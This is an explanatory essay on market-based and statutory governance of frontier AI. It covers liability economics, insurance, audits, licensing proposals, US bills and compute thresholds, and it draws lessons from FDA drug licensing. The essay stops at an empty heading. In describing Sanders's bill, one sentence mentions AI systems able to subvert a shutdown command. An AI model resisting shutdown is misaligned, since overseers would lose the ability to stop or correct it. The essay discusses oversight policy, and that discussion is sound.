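# Market-Based Governance of AI: Licensing, Private Oversight, Insurance and Their Relation to Legislation

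## What market-based governance means and what problems it addresses

Market-based governance of artificial intelligence uses prices, contracts, insurance, paid inspection and conditions on market access to make AI developers take more care. Someone outside the company, such as an insurer, customer, auditor or investor, offers better terms to a safer developer or refuses to deal with a dangerous one, giving developers a financial reason to respond. Under a direct statutory rule, by contrast, a legislature or agency sets requirements for developers and punishes breaches. Under voluntary self-regulation, a company writes its own safety policy and can change it when it becomes inconvenient.

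Market-based governance has loose boundaries. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, count any tool or process that aligns financial incentives with a social or economic goal. They include arrangements ranging from complete self-governance to government mandates with penalties, so a law that requires developers to buy insurance is both a statute and a market mechanism. They do not think market forces alone can protect the public, which leaves open how much legal backing each mechanism needs. That question is hardest to answer for rare and very large harms, which are the harms people mostly worry about with frontier models, the general-purpose systems at or near the highest capability of their time.

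### Licences

A licence is official permission that a developer, a model or an overseer needs to operate. Although the state controls entry and nobody can pay to get round a refusal, licensing becomes part of market governance when permission depends on safety, because spending on safety then brings access to customers. Licensing can also create a market for safety tests by requiring applicants to submit evidence from outside specialists, since few developers would otherwise buy those tests.

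*AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes combining the two. Each AI system would receive a measured risk profile, which insurers would use to price cover, and they would refuse to insure any system without a certificate. An uncertified system would then be uninsurable "and therefore commercially unusable". That conclusion holds where the law or the customer demands proof of insurance, but a developer that is allowed to carry the risk itself could still sell an uninsurable system.

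In debates about AI, the word "licence" covers three different arrangements. A government may license developers or individual models, in which case a refusal keeps the product off the market. It may instead license private bodies that inspect developers for a fee. The state then controls who may inspect, and the developer deals mainly with the inspector. Developers also publish their own "licences", here called model use licences, which are contracts or copyright terms stating what users may and may not do with a model. These involve no official permission, and enforcement usually depends on the developer, who can sue users or cut off their access if they break the terms.

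### Why an unaided market supplies too little safety

An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, gives the example of a lawyer who puts a false answer from ChatGPT into a legal brief. The harm to the lawyer's client is an externality, but the harm to the lawyer is not, because only the lawyer had a contract with OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer. The client had no chance to bargain over the risk. If someone used a frontier model to cause a cyberattack or an epidemic, millions of people would be in the client's position.

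The gap is visible in the formula that Tomei and colleagues use for the value of an AI project to a firm or investor:

risk-adjusted value = E(X) − λ · σ(X)

Here E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is how much returns might vary, and λ is how strongly the decision-maker dislikes risk. They note that E(X) covers only private returns unless someone deliberately adds externalities. A project with a small chance of ruining people outside the firm can therefore score as well as one without it, until a court, a tax or a contract makes the firm pay.

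Hidden information is a separate problem. A developer knows far more about its model and safeguards than a customer, insurer or investor does. Tomei and colleagues model the effect on investors by letting λ grow or shrink exponentially with the information gap. In one version, investors who know little become too cautious and underfund good projects. In the other, they become overconfident and fund bad ones. The formula is illustrative and nobody has estimated it from data, but it seems right that ignorance does not reliably make markets careful. Hidden information also removes the reward for care, since a developer can hardly charge more for precautions that buyers can't see.

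Competition can also push developers to release early. A developer that holds a model back for two more months of testing loses two months of sales, while much of the benefit of the testing goes to strangers. Developers might all prefer that everyone test for longer, yet still release early because none can count on the others to wait. Tomei and colleagues expect competition to have the opposite effect, because the developer with the lower risk attracts capital, gets better terms and wins contracts, and its rivals copy it. Which effect is stronger probably depends on who would bear the loss. Customers will pay for a model that does not leak their data, but it is much less clear that they will pay extra for one that is less useful to someone trying to poison other people.

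The last failure is that some firms are judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay for all the harm they might cause. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, the economist Steven Shavell (2005) argues that such a firm takes too little care and also enters dangerous activities it should stay out of, because in both decisions it counts only the part of the harm it could pay for.

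### Insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence

Tomei and colleagues describe four mechanisms, in a list they say is not exhaustive, that might address some of these problems. Insurance spreads risk, and insurers charge more for dangerous systems, set conditions for cover and exclude risks they won't insure. Auditing uncovers information by having an outside examiner check what a company says about itself. Procurement turns a large buyer's requirements into a standard that suppliers must meet to win the contract. Due diligence, the investigation investors carry out before they commit money, steers capital towards firms that can show they are managing their risks. All four need reliable facts about AI systems, so the paper's main practical recommendation is standardised disclosure.

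Each mechanism has a precedent in another field. When insurers raised premiums on commercial buildings in places prone to natural disasters, owners put on new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. After its security was criticised during the COVID-19 pandemic, Zoom hired the security firms Trail of Bits and NCC Group to examine its systems and strengthened its encryption. NASA's demanding contracts for the Apollo programme raised the reliability of aerospace suppliers. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, which cost BP $65 billion in clean-up and settlements and cut its market value by 55%, investors pressed the company to disclose its liabilities and risks.

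These cases are good evidence that the mechanisms can change behaviour, but only BP did most of its damage to outsiders. The building owners were protecting their own buildings, Zoom's users were themselves at risk and could switch to another service, and NASA was buying spacecraft for its own astronauts. In BP's case, the investor pressure that the paper credits came after the spill, and the company was rich enough to pay. None of the four cases shows a market restraining a firm in advance from a harm to strangers that the firm could not have paid for.

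These mechanisms also depend on law. A liability insurer has a reason to police a developer only for harms the developer would have to pay for, so, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes, the breadth of liability determines how far regulation by insurance can extend. Demand for audits is uncertain too. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) favours stronger government procurement rules but points out that some frontier developers sell nothing to government, and that nobody knows how far insurers, investors and business customers would fill that gap in demand. It treats a legal mandate for audits as a hedge in case market forces are too weak, for instance because of unpriced externalities, but acknowledges that a mandate could go too far and burden developers for little gain in safety.

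### Liability or prior regulation: Shavell's four tests

The law's general remedy for externalities is to let victims sue. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, explains that American developers owe a duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, and may have to pay damages if they negligently cause physical harm or property damage. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argues that there is so little regulation before release that tort law, which covers such suits, largely governs frontier development for now, apart from a few state laws. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives tort law a vital role in the wider AI economy but questions whether it should have a leading role, or any, in frontier development. It objects to proposals to have judges and juries define the care that developers must take against misuse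 by their customers.

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), a working paper published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, is the usual starting point for economists comparing liability with regulation. Liability discourages harm through the threat of damages afterwards, while regulation sets requirements beforehand that apply whether or not harm occurs. Shavell compares them on four factors: who knows the risk better, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone is likely to sue, and what administration costs.

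Differences in knowledge usually favour liability. If a firm understands its activity, the dangers and the cost of precautions better than the state does, it is better to let the firm decide and make it pay for mistakes. Sarel, who applies the tests to ChatGPT, thinks AI developers have this advantage because the technology moves faster than regulators can. Developers probably do know more about the cost of precautions, but it is less clear that they know more about the size of a catastrophic risk, which they may underestimate.

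Once damages exceed what a firm owns, raising them does not deter it further. Sarel leaves open whether AI defendants could pay for the harm they cause, since that depends on whether the defendant is a rich company or a lone programmer and on whether the harm is a botched legal brief or something that spreads to the general public. No developer could realistically pay for the largest harms. A post from LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues that no court could in practice enforce damages of that size, so developers would have too little incentive to prevent such harms.

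Firms also escape liability when nobody sues. This happens when the harm is spread so thinly that no victim finds a case worthwhile, when it appears so late that the evidence has deteriorated, or when nobody can tell who caused it. Sarel expects the harm from a chatbot's false information to spread in many directions, which makes it hard to show that the developer owed a duty of care to any particular victim. Evidence may deteriorate even when the harm is immediate, because the system keeps learning. By the time somebody sues, it may already give the correct answer, and the plaintiff could prove the harm only by elaborate reverse-engineering.

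Administrative cost tends to favour liability again, because courts act only after harm has occurred, whereas a regulator must supervise everyone. But the advantage is smaller than it sounds. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the liability system consumes a dollar or more in legal and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. And since there are few frontier developers, supervising all of them need not cost much compared with the harms in question.

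Sarel concludes that three of the tests tend to favour liability for ChatGPT, and that the likelihood of suit does so only if lawmakers design liability to overcome the obstacles to suing. That seems a fair reading for everyday harms, but for a rare catastrophe the two weakest points in the case for liability, solvency and the likelihood of suit, matter most, and both then favour regulation in advance. This fits Shavell's general conclusion that liability should mainly govern ordinary accidents, while activities with serious hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints.

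### A developer that cannot pay

The distortion can be large. Suppose an accident with a developer's model would cost $10 billion, and the developer has $2 billion. The chance of the accident is 1% a year, and safety work costing $30 million a year would cut it to 0.5%.

The work costs $30 million and is worth $50 million a year to society, because it cuts the risk of a $10 billion loss by half a percentage point. But the developer can lose at most $2 billion, so the same reduction saves it only $10 million a year in expected damages, and it does not spend the money.

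| Expected yearly cost | Without the safety work | With the safety work |
|---|---|---|
| To society | $100m | $80m ($30m work + $50m harm) |
| To the developer | $20m | $40m ($30m work + $10m damages) |

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1983) gives the general form. The socially optimal level of care x minimises x + p(x)·h, where p(x) is the probability of an accident and h is the harm. The firm instead minimises x + p(x)·q·min(h, y), where y is its assets and q is the chance that somebody sues. It therefore takes too little care whenever y is below h or q is below 1.

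If a lawsuit were certain, the developer in the example would need $6 billion in assets before the safety work paid for itself. If the chance of a lawsuit were only one half, even a developer with the full $10 billion would save just $25 million a year and would still refuse to do the work. Even if the possible harm rose to $100 billion, the work would be worth $500 million a year to society but still only $10 million to the developer with $2 billion.

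These figures assume strict liability, under which the injurer pays whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, the more common rule, a developer that did the safety work would owe nothing after an accident, so the work would save it the whole $20 million of expected damages, which is still less than $30 million. The arithmetic changes more for a developer that expects large future profits and would lose them after a disaster. It may behave as though y were well above the cash it could pay in court.

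Limited assets also distort a developer's decision to enter the business. Without the safety work, the developer expects to pay $20 million a year for an activity that costs other people $100 million, so it will go ahead with any project that earns it more than $20 million. One response is to require firms to have enough assets, or insurance instead, before they can enter. Shavell's 2005 analysis shows that an asset test also shuts out poorer firms whose projects are worth having. A $2 billion developer whose model brought a gain of $150 million a year would fail a $10 billion test, although the gain exceeds the expected harm even without safety work. The best asset threshold in his model is therefore always below the full harm.

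The state could instead order the safety work directly, and such an order binds a poor firm as well as a rich one. But the regulator has to know that this work halves the risk. In Shavell's model, the regulator cannot tell one firm's danger from another's, so it sets a uniform standard that is too strict for some and too lax for others. Combining regulation with liability is then often best, because the threat of damages pushes the more dangerous firms beyond the standard, which lets the regulator set it lower. But if firms' assets or the chance of a suit are low enough, no firm does more than the standard requires, and liability adds nothing to regulation.

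## How a licence for developing or releasing a model would work

A regulator that orders safety work has to know which work is worth ordering, and in Shavell's economic models it often doesn't. A licence avoids part of this problem by barring a company from developing or releasing a model until it has shown that doing so is safe enough. The company, which knows the most about the model, then has to produce the evidence, and it loses sales until it does. How much this improves safety depends on details such as whether the licence is required for each company or each model, and what happens when the regulator is late in deciding.

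### What needs the licence

A government could license the company, the training run, the release of a finished model or the computing cluster used for training. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a group that campaigns against superintelligence, combines several of these. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10^25 operations to train. Operations are elementary calculations, such as multiplications, and their total is the usual measure of a training run's size. Cloud providers and data centres that can perform more than 10^17 operations a second would need a compute licence, requiring them to track their hardware and check who their customers are. A company building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence stating the product's purpose and sector.

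The compute licence is meant to stop developers from training outside the system, and its threshold is very low. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 operations a second, so an owner of roughly a hundred would need a licence. A cluster of that size would take more than three years at full speed to perform 10^25 operations. The proposal would therefore cover many universities and small firms that could not train a frontier model in any reasonable time, although a low threshold makes it harder to split a large run across several unlicensed sites.

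A licence for release alone is simpler, but it comes too late to prevent harm from a model that someone steals before release or that the developer uses internally. A training licence brings the regulator in earlier, but at that point nobody knows what the model will be able to do, so the applicant can only describe its plans.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that rules for frontier AI should apply to the company rather than to each model. The paper does not propose a licence, but its reasoning also applies to licensing. Many dangers depend on how a developer behaves across all its work, such as how well it protects its models from theft. A company licence also avoids disputes over whether an updated model counts as a new one, which would be frequent with products that change every few weeks.

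A regulator that found one model unsafe could in principle revoke the developer's company licence, but it probably wouldn't, because that would close a business on which millions of customers depend. Refusing a single release would disrupt fewer people, so developers have more reason to believe the regulator would do it. The best arrangement is probably a company licence covering security and internal practice, with separate approval for the releases that add most to what models can do.

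### Evidence, conditions and withdrawal

Under ControlAI's proposal, applicants would file detailed plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down. Other proposals call for test results, security measures or an outside expert's report. A regulator could treat these as a checklist, or it could demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. Demanding a safety case is stricter, because a developer can complete every item on a checklist without showing that the system is safe. ControlAI wants to ban any system for which nobody can make a robust safety case about its dangerous capabilities.

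The rule for late decisions matters as much as the standard of proof. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate every frontier model before release. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if the deadline passed before the evaluation was finished. The institute concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. Under a true licence, a developer cannot release a model until the regulator approves it, so a staff shortage delays releases instead of letting untested models out. Delays also create pressure to approve applications without proper scrutiny, and ControlAI suggests funding the regulator from industry fees, as the United States partly does for drug approval.

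Approval can also come with conditions. In 2024, four senators published a framework, announced in Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, that covered the hardware, development and deployment of frontier models. It proposed tiers of licence. A low-risk model might be released with open weights, so that anyone could download the numbers that make up the trained model, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers. Tiers let the regulator restrict a doubtful model instead of having to either approve or refuse it. They also give the developer a reason to improve its safeguards, since a better tier means more customers.

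Updates are harder to handle. ControlAI proposes automatic approval for a new application that closely resembles an existing one and brings no significant gain in capability. But a developer can make a model much more capable without retraining it, by giving it new tools or more time to reason. Unless the licence covers those changes, the system in use may soon differ greatly from the one approved.

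Withdrawing a licence is useful only if the regulator can stop the model. ControlAI would let a board of experts order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, announced in July in Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. American administrative law would slow an ordinary withdrawal, because an agency must normally give the licence holder written notice and a chance to comply. The law makes exceptions for wilful breaches and for cases where public health, interest or safety requires faster action, and a dangerous model would presumably qualify. These powers help little once a developer has published the weights, because the regulator cannot recall the copies.

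### Licensing proposals since 2023

Licensing became prominent in the American debate on 16 May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. Under his proposal, the agency could revoke licences. He also called for safety tests and independent audits. That September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for an independent licensing body. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would register with it, test their models before release, manage their data properly and report harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would have to follow conflict-of-interest rules.

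Much of the reasoning came from two academic papers. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) identified three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model can fail, and capable models spread. They called for safety standards and registration, and considered licensing as one way to enforce the standards. In *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, Malgieri and Pasquale (2024) went further, proposing to treat high-risk AI as unlawful until its developer justifies it. The developer would have to show, among other things, that the system is accurate and does not discriminate or manipulate. Malgieri and Pasquale are concerned more with fairness and fundamental rights than with catastrophe, so their licence would apply to modest systems that make decisions about people, most of which Anderljung and colleagues'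 proposal would not cover.

Members of Congress have moved from proposing frameworks to introducing bills. In late 2024, Mitt Romney and several colleagues introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act* in the U.S. Senate. It would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, but it lapsed when that Congress ended. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, it would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release. By then Altman had reversed his position, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

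Interest revived in the autumn of 2026. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The draft would also override state AI laws, so companies would accept federal control in exchange for a single set of rules.

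### The MONITOR Act and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026 (news release, Targeted News Service). It is the most complete licensing bill before Congress. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run a system of evaluations for advanced models, and a developer would need approval before releasing one. Independent verification organizations (IVOs), outside bodies that assess AI systems under government authority, would do the testing instead of the regulator. The government could block a model it considered dangerous.

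The bill therefore has private specialists examine the model and gives public officials the power to refuse approval, which spares the government from recruiting a large technical staff. The officials would still need enough expertise to notice a weak assessment. Of two rival proposals, the FRONTIER Act uses IVOs but sets no binding federal safety standards, while the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. None of the three would override stronger state laws, so a developer with federal approval could still break a state's rules. Large developers are likely to fight that part of the bill hardest.

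Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect put the Trump administration's existing control over releases into law, but it has no Republican sponsor. Schiff introduced it a month before the end of the current Congress. All unpassed bills lapse then, so he would have to reintroduce it in January 2027.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit anyone from developing or deploying AI that surpasses human intelligence, instead of licensing it. Senator Bernie Sanders announced the forthcoming bill on 3 September 2026 and presented it as a way to hold companies to their word. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had each promised in some form to stop or pause if their models advanced beyond what their safeguards could handle.

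Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a pause on development and a new agency, with a board of scientific advisers, to enforce it. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage for dangerous capabilities. It would supervise the removal of some of these capabilities, such as the ability to subvert a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence built despite the ban. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning dissolution, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill's supporters compare these penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

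The threat of prison can deter even a developer that could never pay for the damage from a catastrophe. But heavy criminal penalties need a precisely defined offence, and American courts strike down criminal laws that are too vague for people to know what they forbid. AI systems already surpass people at many tasks and fall short at others, so prosecutors could not rely on a ban on surpassing "human intelligence" unless it had a defined test. Sanders's bill is not among the three frontier AI bills that Hashim and colleagues regarded as serious in December 2026.

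### Why compute thresholds miss frontier models

Lawmakers tend to define frontier models by training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an inspector can check it against hardware records. California's SB 53 of 2025, a transparency law, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25.

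Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring Model Capabilities for Pacing the Frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models advanced the frontier, but a licence with the Californian trigger would have allowed their release without review. Kaplan added that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high, so a regulator would have to rely on the developer's own records to know whether a model exceeded the threshold.

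Lowering the threshold works only temporarily. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. A model that takes 10^26 operations now would take about 3.3 × 10^25 in a year and 1.1 × 10^25 in two. A fixed threshold would stop covering models of that ability almost at once, and lowering it to keep up would bring in smaller and smaller developers. Congress could let an agency adjust the threshold, but the agency would have to keep revising a limit on the computing used to build a model, when the public cares about what the model can do.

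Under a capability trigger, the duty to get a licence might begin when a model can help a novice make a pathogen or can break into well-defended computers. But the developer can find out whether a model has these abilities only after training it, and has an incentive not to test thoroughly. General measures of ability also have problems. In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders suggested basing limits on AI on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

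The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft Great American AI Act covers only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, while state laws use revenue only to identify the large developers among those they cover. A developer's revenue indicates whether it can afford to comply, but is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are, since a well-funded start-up may train a powerful model before it sells anything.

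The cost of a training run is a more relevant measure. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, applied to models whose training both used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. An H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would need about 70 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, or roughly $140 million at $2 an hour. The two thresholds therefore described runs of similar size when the bill was written. But $100 million buys more operations every year, so a developer could soon exceed the compute threshold while spending less than $100 million.

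Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a trigger based on a company's total spending on AI research and development. This seems the best financial trigger, because a laboratory that finds a cheaper way to train usually spends the savings on more experiments, so it remains covered. It would still miss a small firm that cheaply copied someone else's model. Regulators could use total spending to determine which companies need a licence, then use capability tests to determine which of their models need separate approval. Compute would remain useful as a warning that a large training run is about to start.

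### Objections and replies

Thierer and Chilson (2023), in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"*, object that licensing would slow innovation and protect established companies. Application costs are largely fixed, so they burden small firms most. If an application cost $5 million, it would add 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run and 50% to the cost of a $10 million one. Delay also hurts a challenger with one product more than a rival with dozens. Supporters answer that a high threshold exempts small firms. This works only while the threshold stays high, and regulators will face pressure to lower it as capable models become cheaper to train.

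Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how likely a catastrophe is. If ten frontier releases a year each lose $1 billion in benefits while they wait for approval, and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the licence has to reduce the yearly chance of catastrophe by one percentage point to break even. Someone who puts the whole yearly risk at one in a thousand will conclude that the licence isn't worth it, while someone who puts it at one in twenty may support it. Much of the disagreement over licensing is about the size of this risk, and better institutional design won't settle it.

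Regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour those it regulates, is a serious danger with so few applicants. The applicants are rich, know more than the agency, and can offer its staff much better pay. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to American airline routes, admitted no new major carrier in the four decades before deregulation in 1978. Conflict-of-interest rules like those in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework help somewhat, as does publishing the criteria and the reasons for decisions. Funding the agency from fees frees it from annual budget fights but makes its income depend on the companies it judges.

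Licensing would be hard to enforce against open-weight and foreign models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing Is Neither Feasible Nor Effective for Addressing AI Risks*, argue that it cannot keep powerful models out of the wrong hands because the knowledge is too widespread and training is becoming cheaper too quickly. They would rather strengthen society's defences. An American licensing requirement could stop domestic cloud companies from hosting an unapproved foreign model and businesses from selling it, but it could hardly stop people from downloading the weights. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one, so a compute licence would not stop them from using it either.

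The best reply is that even a delay gives defenders time. If unlicensed models are six months behind the best licensed ones, defenders have six months to fix vulnerable software or prepare for new threats before everyone has the same tools. A licence could then complement Kapoor and Narayanan's defences. The argument weakens as the lag shrinks, and it fails if the leading model is open.

It is also unclear whether anyone can test a model's safety well enough to justify refusing a licence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* that safety depends on the setting. A model asked to write a persuasive business email has no information about whether the sender will attach malicious software, so no examination of the model alone can show whether it is safe against phishing. This argument is convincing for everyday misuse, but less so for a small group of abilities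 that would be dangerous in almost any setting, such as giving working instructions for a biological weapon. Licensing could be limited to those abilities.

Testers can prove that a model can give dangerous help by getting it to do so once, but if they fail a hundred times, they may only have not been clever enough. A regulator that treated a clean result as proof of safety would be officially approving an unknown risk, and customers and courts might then trust the model more than they should.

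### Free speech and the need for authority from Congress

In the United States, a requirement to get official permission before speaking is a prior restraint, which courts presume violates the First Amendment. Courts have not settled whether this presumption covers licences for AI models. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled against export rules that required a licence before publishing encryption source code, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion. That ruling is not binding precedent because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld a ban on distributing software that unlocked DVDs. It accepted that code can be speech but held that the government may regulate what code does.

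Model weights are less like ordinary speech than source code is, since nobody can read billions of numbers to learn an idea, but a model's main product is text. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, but higher courts have yet to settle the question. A licence for data centres or training runs looks safest from a free-speech challenge because it controls an industrial activity. A licence for releasing open weights is more open to challenge, since release resembles publication.

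Whether a refusal survived in court would also depend on the reason for it. An agency that blocked a model because it could design a pathogen would be regulating a function. If the agency blocked it for its political answers, it would be regulating content, and courts would probably strike down the rule. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. Applying these rules to a model licence would remove its main advantage, which is that the developer carries the burden and an unanswered application counts as refused. However, in *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the court held that a content-neutral permit system did not have to meet the *Freedman* requirements, provided that it had clear standards and allowed court review. A release licence would therefore be more likely to survive if it named specific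 dangerous capabilities instead of applying a general public-interest test.

An agency also needs legal authority to require a licence. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency claiming power over a question of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. These decisions make it risky to base a licensing system on older laws, as the administration did when it used export controls against frontier models in 2026. The Center for American Progress calls the result "the functional equivalent of a licensing regime", imposed without explicit authority from Congress and in near-total secrecy.

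A developer could challenge such a system in court, but it may not want to antagonise the officials who decide when its next model can go on sale. A system with weak legal authority can therefore operate for years without a ruling. The MONITOR Act would supply the missing authority. Congress would still have to give the agency what the courts call an intelligible principle to follow. Judges rarely strike down a statute for lacking one, but a vague instruction to keep AI safe would leave officials the kind of discretion that troubled the judges in *Bernstein*.

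## What the licensing of drugs, aircraft and reactors shows

Congress has given several agencies the explicit licensing power that AI regulators lack. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses drugs, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses aircraft designs, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses reactors. Each has used its power long enough to leave a record of the benefits and drawbacks of licensing.

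### Drugs

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid form of a drug for throat infections after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a plan for licensing frontier models, describes how Congress responded. A 1938 law made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could sell it unless the FDA objected within 60 days. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required proof that a drug works. It also barred companies from selling a new drug until the FDA approved it.

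The FDA approves a drug for particular uses, based on trials that grow in stages. After laboratory and animal tests, the company tests the drug on perhaps 20 to 100 volunteers to study safety and dose, then on up to several hundred patients, and finally on several hundred to several thousand, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. FDA reviewers then have six to ten months to decide. The stages limit how many people take a drug while little is known about it. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a similar sequence would keep AI developers in touch with regulators throughout development and reduce surprises after approval. The nearest equivalent would be releasing a model to a few vetted users before releasing it to the public.

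Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If a side effect strikes one patient in 1,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 5% chance of including no case (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). A drug with that side effect would hurt 10,000 people if ten million took it. The FDA therefore keeps monitoring drugs after approval, and a 2007 law strengthened this surveillance and added new requirements for clinical studies (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*). The agency can withdraw an approval, but companies often act first, as Merck did when it took the painkiller Vioxx off the market in 2004.

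Taxpayers paid for drug reviews until 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026) reports that reviews took an average of more than 29 months when the fees began and now take a median of 12 months for a standard application and eight for a priority one. The Chamber is a business lobby and compares an average with a median, but the improvement is too large to be an artefact of that comparison.

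The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists fiscal 2027 fees of $4,600,753 for an application with clinical data and $416,857 a year for each approved product. A small business may get a waiver for its first application. *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, reports that the agency sets the fees by dividing a revenue target of about $1.5 billion among the applications and products it expects. Approving one more drug therefore hardly changes the agency's income.

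The pressure comes from the conditions attached to the fees. The FDA promised to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months, and Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years, next by September 2027. In 2008 the Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues tested whether the deadlines led to worse decisions. They compared drugs approved shortly before a deadline with other drugs, and counted how many the manufacturer later withdrew or had to sell with the FDA's most severe warning. In the first version of the study, 14% of near-deadline drugs had such problems, compared with 3% of the others.

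The FDA pointed out errors in the data, and Carpenter conceded some of them but also found mistakes in the agency's records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others, all approved between 1993 and 2005. Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs, so reclassifying a handful would noticeably change the result. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reports that Vioxx was one of the near-deadline approvals. The FDA's drug chief, Janet Woodcock, replied that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready and could always refuse.

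Carpenter and other colleagues published a further analysis in 2012. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reworked it with corrected data and additional variables, and found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, but the criticism is reasonable, and the evidence that deadlines cause harm is suggestive at best. Reviewers take longer over a drug with doubtful results, so doubtful drugs would tend to bunch up before the deadline even if nobody hurried.

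People also die when useful drugs are approved late. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, argues that a strict FDA deprives patients of useful treatments and discourages companies from developing new ones. Suppose 20 new drugs would each prevent 200 deaths a year. Approving them a year earlier would save 4,000 lives. Even if haste caused the whole ten-point gap in Carpenter's corrected figures, only two more of the 20 drugs would have severe problems, and each would have to kill 2,000 people to cancel the gain.

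That calculation favours speed unless the worst approvals are very harmful. An FDA scientist estimated that Vioxx caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, and the harm from one such drug could outweigh the benefit of approving many others sooner. This applies even more to AI, because most of the expected harm may come from a single model.

### Carpenter and Ezell on an FDA for AI

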